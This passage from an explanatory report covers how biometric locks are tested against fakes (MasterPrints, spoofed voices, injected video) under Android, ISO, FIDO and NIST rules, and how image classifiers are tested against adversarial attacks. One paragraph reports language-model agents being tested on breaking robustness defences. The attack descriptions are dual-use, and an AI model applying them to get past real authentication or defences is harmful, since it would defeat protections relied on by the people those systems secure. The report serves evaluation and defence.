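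A MasterPrint is a partial print that happens to match many people. Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey (2022), in *Mitigating MasterPrint vulnerability by employing minutiae geometry*, require it to match at least 4% of the people enrolled. A guess of 1234 unlocks a PIN-based system about 4% of the time, according to Memon in NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?*. Roy and colleagues used commercial matching software to search for MasterPrints among 8,200 partial prints.

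CAE Community slides on the study give results for an attacker who tries five MasterPrints on each user, with the FMR set at 0.1%. The five matched 26.46% of users in one data set and 65.20% in another. The best of the five must have matched at least a fifth of those users, which is at least 5% of all users in the first data set and 13% in the second. Choosing good prints doesn't explain all of the difference from 0.1%, because success also varied greatly with the number of impressions stored per finger, and those would help a random stranger too.

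Synthetic MasterPrints did slightly better than ones taken from real fingers. The first synthetic ones were only lists of features, but a later team, which included all three original researchers, generated complete fingerprint images. Identity Week's *masterprints used to hack fingerprint systems* reports that these images matched falsely about one time in five, in a database where a random print did so one time in a thousand. These results are for images in software, and the vein experiment suggests that an attacker would succeed less often with a physical finger made from one.

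### Detectors and unfamiliar fakes

Developers have responded with detectors that try to tell fakes from live traits. A recogniser like FaceNet accepts almost every photograph of its target, so nearly all the protection has to come from the detector. But the survey *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (2020) reports that face-spoof detectors are themselves vulnerable to direct attack and to samples unlike those in their training data.

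A developer trains a detector on particular kinds of attack, such as silicone masks made from one recipe or speech from one synthesiser. The detector may learn traces found only in those attacks, such as the glare of one type of screen, and may therefore miss other kinds. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) gives this problem as a reason for public competitions. Early research on fake speech mostly used private recordings of a few kinds of attack, so good results might not have carried over to others. The LivDet competitions test detectors for fake fingerprints and irises, and the ASVspoof competitions test detectors for fake speech.

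ASVspoof organisers give entrants a training set and a development set to build and adjust their detectors, then score the detectors on an evaluation set. The usual score is the equal error rate (EER), which here is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects.

In the 2021 competition, the organisers supplied no new training data to match the test. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) nevertheless reports an EER of 1.32% for the best detector in the logical-access task. In the deepfake task, results were promising in the progress phase but notably worse in the final evaluation. The organisers suspected a high degree of overfitting, meaning that detectors had adapted too closely to the data used to develop them. In the physical-access task, which used replayed recordings, results were similar in both phases but worse than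 for logical access. A small gap between phases can therefore mean that a detector does poorly in both.

The ASVspoof 5 challenge was harder (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2024). Volunteers contributed the attacks, which they could try out on stand-in detectors, and the organisers included adversarial attacks for the first time. The training and development sets each have eight attacks and the evaluation set has 16, according to *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024). The attacks significantly compromised the organisers' baseline detectors. Entrants' detectors did substantially better, but the attackers could no longer adjust their recordings in response.

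*Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) gives figures for nine more recent detectors on the same data. Each uses one of two versions of a pretrained speech model called XLS-R, and they differ in how the researchers altered the training recordings to add variety. All nine had a higher EER on the evaluation set than on the development set. The table shows the three that use the XLS-R 128 version.

| Detector | EER, development set | EER, evaluation set |
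|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34% | 4.75% |
| B | 1.82% | 4.17% |
| C | 2.39% | 4.22% |

A developer choosing among the three detectors by their development set results would have picked Detector A, which has by far the lowest error rate on that set. On the evaluation set, its error rate is 14 times as high and the highest of the three. Across all nine detectors, the EER ranged from 0.34% to 3.26% on the development set but only from 4.17% to 5.22% on the evaluation set, so large differences in development EER were a poor guide to differences in evaluation EER.

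Unfamiliar attacks may explain only part of this rise. Developers adjust their detectors on the development set, which makes the results there look better, and the evaluation attacks may be harder to detect. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, a tester could train one detector on every attack species and another on all but one, then compare the two on the species left out.

An EER pooled over all the attacks also doesn't show how well a detector handles each one. If the 16 evaluation attacks are equally common, an EER of 4.75% could mean that detector A accepts about 5% of the samples from each attack, or 76% of those from one attack and none from the others.

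### How often attackers try, and how skilled they are

Vance Bjorn, chief technology officer of the fingerprint company Digital Persona, said he was not greatly surprised by the result with gelatine fingers but disputed how easy the attack was. In a press report carried by the mailing list Information Security News, he called it "a fairly elaborate process which worked in a lab environment" and said manufacturers had many possible countermeasures.

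Bjorn's point about skill has merit. Researchers can practise, discard bad moulds and photograph willing volunteers in good light, while a thief may have a smudged print and one chance. The laboratory rate therefore probably overstates such a thief's chance of success. It may understate a determined attacker's chance, because researchers who record a set of fakes in advance do not keep improving the ones that fail. The wolf experiments assume complete knowledge of the algorithm, which few attackers of a commercial product would have unless its design leaked or they worked it out.

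Spoofing experiments also cannot show how common attacks are. Suppose a system accepts 0.1% of ordinary strangers and 99.8% of photographs, and people other than the owner make a million attempts on it. If 100 of those attempts use a photograph, the system wrongly admits about 1,000 strangers and 100 photographs. If 10,000 do, it admits about 990 strangers and 9,980 photographs, even though its two laboratory error rates are the same.

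Even the choice of the best detector can depend on the share of recordings that are fake, which is unknown. Besides the equal error rate (EER), ASVspoof 5 uses a cost measure that assumes this share is 5% and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine speaker. In *Unmasking Deepfakes*, the detector with the lowest cost ranked outside the top ten by EER, at 5.44%.

The assumed 5% share of fakes matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose one detector rejects 1% of genuine speakers and accepts 10% of fakes, while a stricter one rejects 4% and accepts 2%. With the competition's costs and 5% fakes, the stricter detector's expected cost is about a fifth lower. With one fake per thousand recordings, its expected cost is between three and four times as high as the lenient detector's, because it rejects more genuine speakers and there are few fakes to stop. Researchers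 cannot measure the true share in a laboratory, because they decide how many fakes to present.

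## How biometric tests report ordinary errors and attacks

Phone makers used to describe a biometric lock by how often it accepts a random stranger (the false accept rate, or FAR) and how often it rejects its owner (the false reject rate, or FRR). Mohan pointed out that neither rate accounts for an active attacker.

Android 8.1 therefore introduced two more metrics. The spoof accept rate (SAR) is how often a lock accepts a recording of the owner's trait, such as a photograph or a replayed voice. The imposter accept rate (IAR) is how often it accepts a person who imitates the owner, for example by copying their accent.

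### Android's limits on fakes

Google used the two new rates to classify locks as strong, if their SAR and IAR were both 7% or lower, or weak. It based the 7% limit on existing fingerprint locks, not on an estimate of how much risk owners could bear. According to Mohan, most fingerprint locks had rates of about 7%, so this seemed a suitable starting standard for other traits, and Google might lower it as sensors improved. A weak lock could open the phone but not approve payments, and after four idle hours the phone asked for a PIN, pattern, password or strong biometric. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that the limit for a strong lock should be closer to 1%.

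Android now has three biometric classes. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sets their error limits, and *Biometrics* lists what each class may do. The limits refer to attack species, which are sets of fakes made in the same way. Level A species are easier to make than Level B species, which take more time, skill or money.

| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted, all species together | 0–7% | 7–20% | 20–30% |
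| Fakes accepted, Level A species | up to 7% | up to 20% | up to 30% |
| Fakes accepted, Level B species | up to 20% | up to 30% | up to 40% |
| Fakes accepted, any single species | up to 40% | up to 40% | up to 40% |
| Strangers accepted | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Owner rejected | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Can unlock the phone | yes | yes | yes |
| Can confirm identity in apps | yes | yes | no |
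| Can release apps' cryptographic keys | yes | no | no |
| Longest time before the phone asks for a PIN, pattern or password | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The limits on ordinary errors are the same in every class, so a lock's class depends on how well it rejects fakes and how well the phone protects the software that processes the image. In Classes 2 and 3, even an attacker who controls the operating system must not be able to read the raw image or insert a synthetic one.

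The limit for a single species is much looser than the others. In Class 3, Android allows a single species to succeed up to 40% of the time, though it strongly recommends at most 7%. Suppose a laboratory tries six Level A and eight Level B species equally often, and one Level A species works 40% of the time while the rest never work. The success rate is then 6.7% for Level A and 2.9% overall, so the lock meets the Class 3 spoof limits. But an attacker who knows which species works would have a 92% chance of at least one success in five independent tries.

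Android's rules also allow a Class 1 lock to accept printed photographs in up to 40% of attempts, so a phone can comply and still be one of the many that Which? unlocked with a photograph.

Testers must first show that a fake would pass as the owner if the phone had no spoof detection, because otherwise a rejection wouldn't show that the detection works. They then enrol at least ten people, make at least ten attempts on each and divide the successes by the total number of attempts. Android recommends enough attempts for a margin of error of five percentage points, which it says takes about 32 hours of testing with ten people. A lock measured at 7% could then have a true rate from 2% to 12%, so some locks near a class boundary will be misclassified. A margin of one point would take about 800 hours.

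### Rating each species separately

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard usually known as ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines three main rates for these tests:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks from one species that a spoof detector classes as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector classes as attacks.
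- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks from one species that the complete system accepts.

APCER and BPCER measure only the detector, while IAPAR measures the whole system, in which a fake must get past the detector and also match the target's template.

The standard has testers rate each species separately, and its introduction explains why with an example. One system detects every fake from nine species and none from a tenth, so it detects 90% of attacks overall. Another detects 85% of the fakes from every species. In a security analysis the first system is worse, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. It would be better only if something prevented attackers from using that species.

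For an attacker with a given level of knowledge, skill and resources, ISO/IEC takes the rate for the most successful species the attacker could use. If the attacker could use all ten, the APCER is 100% for the first system and 15% for the second.

These rates are less stable than ordinary error rates. Testers should get a similar FRR with a second representative group of users, but there may be no representative set of fakes. Fingerprint fakes alone can vary in material, thickness, moisture and age, and ISO/IEC estimates that current materials could produce tens of thousands of species. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still would not apply to the next new material. An APCER above zero proves only that a fake can work, because a more skilled tester might achieve a higher rate with the same species. Laboratories may not reproduce each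 other's figures.

The standard does not set a pass mark, though many people believe it does, and marketing encourages this belief. For example, ID R&D, which sells face-spoof detectors, says its product achieved perfect scores against the standard at "Level 2, the highest level" in tests by the laboratory iBeta. Level 1 in these tests includes photographs and videos, and Level 2 includes three-dimensional masks.

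ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test and report, but not what error rate is acceptable. Its levels of evaluation refer to the part of the system under test, which may be the detector, the capture device or the full system. Laboratories, certification schemes and governments set the pass marks. A buyer who reads that a product "passed" ISO/IEC 30107-3 therefore needs to find out whose pass mark it met and which attack species it was tested against.

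### Adding rejected users to accepted fakes

A detector's maker can lower its APCER by making it stricter, but the detector will then reject more genuine users. The 2023 edition of the standard added a measure that counts both kinds of error, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR):

RIAPAR = FRR + IAPAR, both measured at the same fixed threshold.

ID R&D gives a worked example with 10,000 genuine samples and 1,000 attacks. The detector wrongly rejects 420 genuine samples, and the matcher rejects another five, so the FRR is 425 out of 10,000, or 4.25%. Four attacks get past the detector and three of them match their targets, so the IAPAR is three out of 1,000, or 0.3%. The RIAPAR is the sum of the two rates, 4.55%.

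This calculation follows the standard's definition. The company also writes the FRR as BPCER plus the matcher's false non-match rate. This sum is an approximation because the matcher processes only the 9,580 genuine samples that the detector accepted, but the difference is negligible here.

ID R&D has a commercial reason to favor RIAPAR, because it advertises its product as rejecting few genuine users. Its argument is still sound, since a system that rejected everyone would have a perfect IAPAR of zero but a RIAPAR of 100%.

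However, the sum does not show how much each error contributes. A system with an FRR of 0.3% and an IAPAR of 4.25% also has a RIAPAR of 4.55%, although it accepts about 14 times as many fakes. RIAPAR also leaves out the FAR, so it does not show whether a system accepts too many ordinary strangers. IAPAR applies to one species at a time, so a system has a separate RIAPAR for each species, and a single figure means little unless the tester names the species.

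### Pass marks for certification and government use

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for logging in without passwords, certifies biometric components at four levels. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) has laboratories test six Level A and eight Level B species, with 15 test subjects. The system must stay within the IAPAR limit for every species, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. The limit is 15% at BioLevels 1 and 1+ and 7% at BioLevels 2 and 2+. The plus sign means a stricter test of ordinary errors, with at least 245 subjects instead of 25.

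The document is inconsistent about which levels the FAR limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to. Its table of criteria lists BioLevels 1+ and 2+, but a later passage lists BioLevels 2 and 2+. The table is more likely to be right, because 25 people form only 300 pairs. By the rule of three, even 300 comparisons without an error would give an upper limit of about 1%, which is 100 times higher than 1 in 10,000.

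FIDO's limits on fakes were once looser. A January 2018 draft allowed one of six Level A species and one of four Level B species to exceed 20%, as long as every species stayed below 50%. FIDO changed the requirement to 7% in 2020 and introduced the two limits of 15% and 7% in 2021.

A separate FIDO programme covers remote identity checks, in which a person sends a selfie and the system compares it with the photograph in an identity document. These systems must accept no more than 7% of fakes from any species and fewer than 4% overall. The two limits detect different weaknesses. A system that accepts 6% of fakes from every species meets the first limit but fails the second. A system that accepts 20% from one of 14 equally tested species and none from the others fails only the first, because its overall rate is 1.4%.

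NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for US government services set separate limits on ordinary errors and on fakes, for the same reason Google does. The table compares the main requirements.

| Rules | Strangers accepted | Genuine users rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, Class 3 | 1 in 50,000 | 10% | 7% overall, 40% for any species |
| FIDO Alliance, BioLevel 1 | 1 in 100 | 7% | 15% for each species |
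| FIDO Alliance, BioLevel 1+ | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 15% for each species |
| FIDO Alliance, BioLevel 2 | 1 in 100 | 7% | 7% for each species |
| FIDO Alliance, BioLevel 2+ | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 7% for each species |
| FIDO Alliance, remote face check, Level 2 | 1 in 3,000 | 7% for a photographed document, 5% for an electronic image | 7% for each species, 4% overall |
| NIST | 1 in 10,000 | 5% (recommended) | 7% (recommended) |

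BioLevel 1+ has a stricter limit for strangers than BioLevel 2 but a looser one for fakes, so neither certificate is simply better. In every row, the limit for fakes is far higher than the limit for strangers. NIST's limits allow a system to accept a fake 700 times as often as a stranger.

NIST requires systems to meet its limit on false matches for every demographic group, but only recommends its limit on how often fakes are accepted (IAPAR). It requires spoof detection for faces, recommends it for fingerprints and irises, and bans voice comparison. An earlier draft recommended an IAPAR limit of 15%, according to a comment by FaceTec, a face verification company that wanted the limit to be zero.

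No test of this size could establish a rate of zero. If a laboratory presents a species 150 times, ten times for each of 15 people, and the system rejects every fake, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The test is also imprecise near the 7% limit. A system that accepts 10% of fakes from one species would have about one chance in nine of scoring below 7%, assuming that the attempts are independent. To guard against chance results, FIDO applies its limits for strangers and genuine users to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, but it applies the limit for fakes to the measured rate itself. The FIDO Alliance assumes that vendors will aim well below the limits so that they do not fail by chance.

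The rates in the last column are not fully comparable, because the rules count failed captures differently. Suppose testers present a fake 100 times, the sensor fails to get a usable image 40 times, and the system accepts the fake six times. The FIDO Alliance counts failed captures as unsuccessful attacks, so the rate is 6%. Android excludes them from the total, so the rate is six out of 60, or 10%. The system would therefore meet a 7% limit only under the FIDO Alliance's rule.

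A limit on the IAPAR also does not limit an attacker's chance of success over several tries. NIST's guidelines allow systems with spoof detection to accept ten failed attempts in a row before imposing delays, and up to 100 in total. If a fake has a 7% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, it has a 52% chance of working within ten tries and is almost certain to work within 100. The real chance is probably lower, because a fake that fails once may keep failing for the same reason. NIST also allows biometrics only together with a physical device, which helps protect people from a remote attacker but not from a thief who already has their phone.

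### Combining the errors into one cost

Voice recognition researchers often combine ordinary errors and attacks into one expected cost. The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) does this for systems in which a voice has to pass both a spoof detector and a speaker recogniser. It uses the error rates of the two parts to calculate how often the whole system will make each kind of mistake.

Some newer systems use a single neural network both to verify the speaker and to detect spoofed speech, so they have no separate parts to measure. *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an "architecture-agnostic" cost function that needs only the whole system's error rates. This was the primary measure in one of the two main tracks of the ASVspoof 5 challenge, according to *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024), which proposes training systems to minimise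 it directly.

Let g, s and f be the shares of attempts that come from genuine users, ordinary strangers and people with fakes, which add up to 1. Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the costs of rejecting a genuine user, accepting a stranger and accepting a fake. The expected cost per attempt is

C₁ × g × FRR + C₂ × s × FAR + C₃ × f × IAPAR.

As with the voice detectors, the assumed share of each type of attempt and cost of each error can change which system looks better. Suppose system X has an FRR of 4.25% and an IAPAR of 0.3%, as in ID R&D's example. System Y has an FRR of 1% and an IAPAR of 3.55%, so both have a RIAPAR of 4.55%. Both accept 0.01% of strangers, who make 1% of all attempts. Rejecting a genuine user has a cost of 1, and accepting a stranger or a fake has a cost of 10.

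| Share of attempts that use a fake | Cost of X per 1,000 attempts | Cost of Y per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42.1 | 10.3 |
| 1% | 42.0 | 13.4 |
| 5% | 41.5 | 27.2 |
| 20% | 39.6 | 78.9 |

System Y costs less than System X until fakes make up about 9% of attempts. System X's cost falls slightly as fakes become more common, because it has fewer genuine users to reject.

The assumed cost matters just as much. If accepting a fake costs 100 instead of 10, the order reverses once just 1% or so of attempts use a fake. A bank that loses thousands of pounds to each successful fake and a gym that loses the price of a visit could therefore make opposite choices from the same test results.

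The share of fakes may also depend on which system the buyer chooses. If criminals find that fakes work well on system Y, more of them will try, and an estimate of the share based on past attacks will be too low. To repeat the calculation with different assumptions, a buyer needs the FRR, FAR and IAPAR as well as the combined cost.

### New kinds of fake and injected video

Tests by species cover only the fakes that testers know how to make. Android acknowledges that its tests mainly use copies of the target's face or finger. They do not cover other inputs that might fool a recogniser, such as patterns of light or images that act like the MasterPrints described earlier, so a lock could pass every test and still be open to such an attack. Android notes that nobody has yet shown these attacks to work against face locks that measure depth, but it considers it plausible that future research will,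 and plans to revise the tests if that happens.

An attacker can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, feeding a recorded or synthetic video directly into the software, which treats it as live. Even an IAPAR of zero is no evidence that a system resists injection, because the ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the capture device. FIDO added deepfake videos to its presentation attacks in 2023, but testers show these to the camera, so its test does not cover injection either.

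For remote face checks, the FIDO Alliance requires vendors to document their protections against injection attacks. The laboratory must check that the documents meet the requirement, but it does not have to attack the system. Possible protections include shining coloured lights on the face in a random order or asking the person to say an unexpected phrase, so that an attacker would have to produce a matching video immediately. FIDO expects these protections to help particularly against less sophisticated attackers, and says that future versions of the requirements may include penetration testing.

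Other rules are meant to establish where the video came from. NIST recommends checking the sensor and its device. If a central server compares the faces, the system must authenticate the sensor or device before capturing the sample. Android requires phones to label each camera, and each frame from it, as built-in, external or virtual, which can help an app detect that a virtual camera has replaced the real one. The phone supplies these labels, so they offer less protection if the attacker controls its operating system.

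Certification of injection defences began more recently. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has published criteria for the new edition, which requires detection of injection attacks. The face-verification company iProov (2025) says its product passed a laboratory test at Level 4 of CEN/TS 18099, a European specification for injection attacks. This is the vendor's own account, and a buyer cannot learn from a pass at a named level how many injection attacks the laboratory tried or how many succeeded.

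## Experiments on image classifiers and Go programs

An attack on an image classifier is computed, unlike the fake fingers that a biometrics laboratory has to mould by hand, so researchers can run the same attack on thousands of pictures and compare many classifiers under the same rules. Over the past decade they have used such attacks to test hundreds of defences. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), papers on a new defence usually report both average accuracy, which this field calls clean accuracy, and robust accuracy.

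Robust accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy, because the attacker may also leave a picture unchanged. But robust accuracy alone doesn't show how much a defence has reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. A classifier with 60% robust accuracy may classify 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, or only 65%.

### A robustness test step by step

The tester first limits how much the attacker may change an image. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the most common limit lets each colour value of each pixel change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the limit is usually 4 steps.

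An attack then searches within the limit for a picture that the classifier gets wrong. Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. The attack changes the picture slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

One attack may miss an error that another would find. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, therefore runs four attacks in sequence and counts a picture as a failure if any of them works. The first two follow the gradients of different loss functions and adjust their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth changes random squares of the picture, using only the network's outputs. Testers do not have to tune AutoAttack, so they cannot weaken it by choosing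 poor settings.

In the documentation for *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test a classifier from 2019 on 50 pictures. It labels 46 correctly. A simple gradient attack reduces that to 29, or 58%. AutoAttack's first attack causes errors on 19 of the 46, and its second causes one more, which leaves 26 correct, or 52%. On the full ranking, the same classifier has an average accuracy of 89.69% and a robust accuracy of 59.53%. With only 50 pictures in the example, the difference between 52% and 59.53% could be due to chance.

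For four of the rankings, the table shows the most robust model as of May 2026 and the ordinary model listed for comparison. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. In the second row, the limit applies to the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

| Data set and limit | Most robust model: average accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Ordinary model: average accuracy | Ordinary model: robust accuracy |
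|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.22% | 42.66% | none listed | none listed |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Without an attack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is more accurate than the most robust one under the per-value limit, but the attack makes the ordinary classifier misclassify every picture. Most of the robust models resist attacks because of adversarial training, in which developers attack the training pictures and train the network on the altered versions. Even the best robust model misclassifies more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack.

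### Why early claims of robustness failed

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find more errors. The measured figures in many early papers were far too high.

One common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless without removing the errors. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before the picture reaches the network. A very small change then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Some pictures within the limit still cause errors, and an attacker can find them by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step when calculating the gradient.

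In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* described checks that can expose a weak attack. A larger limit on changes to the input should never make an attack less successful, an attacker who sees inside the network should do at least as well as one who does not, and an attacker with no limit should succeed every time. If a test fails one of these checks, the attack is probably too weak.

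The advice did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 defences from leading conferences, although the papers proposing them had generally attempted adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In the same year, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models with AutoAttack. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had, often by more than ten percentage points (Talluri, *AUTO-ART*, 2026).

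Similar failures have continued. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean a picture before classifying it. Talluri reports that the method's apparent robustness collapsed once Kassis and colleagues calculated the gradients correctly and accounted for the generator's randomness. Li and colleagues found that even TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, shows gradient masking under some training settings.

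To keep its comparisons reliable, RobustBench accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation process for each picture. Croce and colleagues say that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, except for some that come with a mathematical guarantee. The ranking therefore leaves out many defences that AutoAttack could not test fairly, and a developer who uses one needs an adaptive attack to test it.

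The ranking also accepts results from adaptive attacks and records each model's lowest known robust accuracy. These results can change which model ranks first. Bunzel's figures, which come from AutoAttack alone, put the CIFAR-10 model MeanSparse first with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, just below the leader's 73.71%, presumably because a later attack was more effective.

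In 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could carry out adaptive attacks, which take skill. According to Talluri, two agents broke 75% and 54% of defences rewritten as simplified exercises, but only 13% and 21% of defences in their original research code. More recent models may do better.

### Faulty attack software and a single limit

Even a well-designed attack can be weak if the software that runs it is faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, which compares 102 attack implementations on nine networks. For each network, AttackBench measures the robust accuracy that every attack leaves at each size of change, then combines the lowest accuracies into a single curve. An attack's "optimality" measures how close its curve comes to the combined one, and 100% means that the two match at every size. All attacks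 have the same query limit, which counts both the network's answers and its gradient calculations.

APGD, the gradient attack that AutoAttack uses, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say these differences often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Some implementations also crash under particular conditions. Two laboratories could therefore report the same attack and limit but give very different robust accuracies for one classifier. Evaluators need to state the library, its version and the settings as well as the attack.

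The size of the limit can also change how classifiers rank. Suppose classifier A has a robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255, while B has 65% and 35%. A ranks higher at the smaller limit and B at the larger one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found many such reversals among 30 defences. When they varied the limit on total change, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. When they varied the per-value limit, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. They recommend measuring robust accuracy over a range of limits, which also shows how quickly each classifier's accuracy falls as the limit grows.

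Their results for AutoAttack itself are more reassuring. Under the per-value limit, it scored at least 98% for optimality on all 13 defences they set aside for testing. Under the limit on total change, its lowest score was 93.7%. Their own combinations of attacks matched or beat it on 10 of the 13 defences under the first limit and 12 under the second, usually by small margins. These scores compare AutoAttack with a pool of known attacks, so a new kind of attack could still reveal a larger gap.

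### Comparing robust models with ordinary ones

In RobustBench's figures for ImageNet, the most robust model has a higher average accuracy than the ordinary one (78.62% against 76.52%), but it also uses a newer type of network. The robust model is a Swin-L, while the ordinary one is a ResNet-50, a design from 2015. To measure how robust training affects average accuracy, we would need to know how accurate a Swin-L is without it.

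Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary models, subtracting the ordinary model's average accuracy from that of the adversarially trained one. The table gives the mean gap to the best ordinary model for each data set, and to an ordinary model of the same design where he had a published figure for one.

| Data set and limit | Robust models | Their mean average accuracy | Best ordinary model | Mean gap to the best | Mean gap to the same design (models compared) |
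|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | 99.50% | −12.01 points | −7.92 points (41) |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 99.50% | −7.71 points | −4.04 points (9) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | 96.08% | −29.47 points | −13.96 points (10) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | 91.00% | −17.88 points | −8.52 points (30) |

A company that could deploy any classifier should look at the gap to the best ordinary model, because that is the accuracy it would give up by choosing a robust one. A researcher who wants to know how much adversarial training lowers accuracy should compare models of the same design, since the gap to the best ordinary model also includes the effects of different networks and training data.

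For about half of the models, Bunzel had no published figure for the same design and used one for a related design instead. Including these stand-ins raises the mean gap for CIFAR-100 from 13.96 to 17.47 points, but at least part of this increase seems to come from an error. His figures for the most robust CIFAR-100 model imply that its stand-in has an accuracy of 95.34%. He gives the same accuracy for that stand-in on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. The comparisons without stand-ins are therefore more reliable, although two of them include ten models or fewer.

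These figures are not exact either, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from various papers and software collections, whose training methods differ. Some robust models also had extra training data, which may make robust training appear to reduce ordinary accuracy less than it does. He proposes training the ordinary and robust versions of each design under the same conditions.

The usual two numbers aren't enough to decide whether to use a robust model, because the decision also depends on how accurate an ordinary model would be. Bunzel gives the example of a robust classifier with 84% average accuracy. If an ordinary classifier would reach 86%, a company might accept the loss as a kind of insurance, but if it would reach 94%, the robust one might be unusable. A small gap in accuracy can also mean a large relative difference in error rates. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the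 per-value limit misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered pictures, nearly 13 times the 0.50% for the best ordinary model.

These gaps measure what existing methods cost. They do not settle the theoretical dispute described earlier about whether some cost is unavoidable.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

A classifier that resists one kind of change may be unusually weak against another. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary one got 74.4% right, and the other three got between 22.0% and 38.8%. This tested natural robustness, and fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the data set's kinds of distortion.

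Robustness to one deliberate attack may not carry over to another. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) compares two kinds of attack, one with a limit on the change to each colour value and the other with a limit on the sum of all changes. Training against the first kind initially helped against both. With stronger training, resistance to the second kind fell while resistance to the first stayed about the same.

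OpenAI proposed a measure for this, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR). A tester attacks the classifier with a kind of change that its developers did not train it on, averages its accuracy over several sizes of change, and compares the result with that of a classifier trained against this very attack:

UAR = 100 × (mean accuracy of the classifier under test) / (mean accuracy of the specially trained one).

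If the classifier averages 20% and the specially trained one 50%, the UAR is 40. A score near 100 means the classifier does about as well as if its developers had known of the attack in advance. The comparison accounts for some attacks being harder to resist than others. OpenAI also warned that too narrow a range of sizes could reverse the conclusion, and suggested testing with artificial fog and snow that an attacker optimises to cause errors.

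In an April 2026 preprint, Talluri used a testing program called AUTO-ART to test ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with several kinds of change. The abstract gives a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. In the results section, however, 23.5 points is the gap between robust accuracy under the usual per-value limit and accuracy for the worst kind of change. Accuracy averaged over the kinds of change was 12.3 points below the same baseline, so the gap between average and worst case was 11.2 points.

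The 23.5-point drop is a tentative measure of how much a test with one kind of change can miss. Three of the ten robust accuracies in the preprint do not match those that RobustBench lists for the named models. One model has 71.07% in the preprint and 63.35% on RobustBench. The size of the drop also depends on the limits set for each kind of change, because any classifier will fail if the changes are allowed to be large enough. And the worst case here is the lowest accuracy for any single kind of change, so an attacker who picks the most effective kind for each picture could lower accuracy further.

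Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues tested 16 models in 2023 against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. They found that average robustness had improved over time, but that in the worst case the models were less accurate than random guessing, which is right about 10% of the time on a data set with ten classes.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

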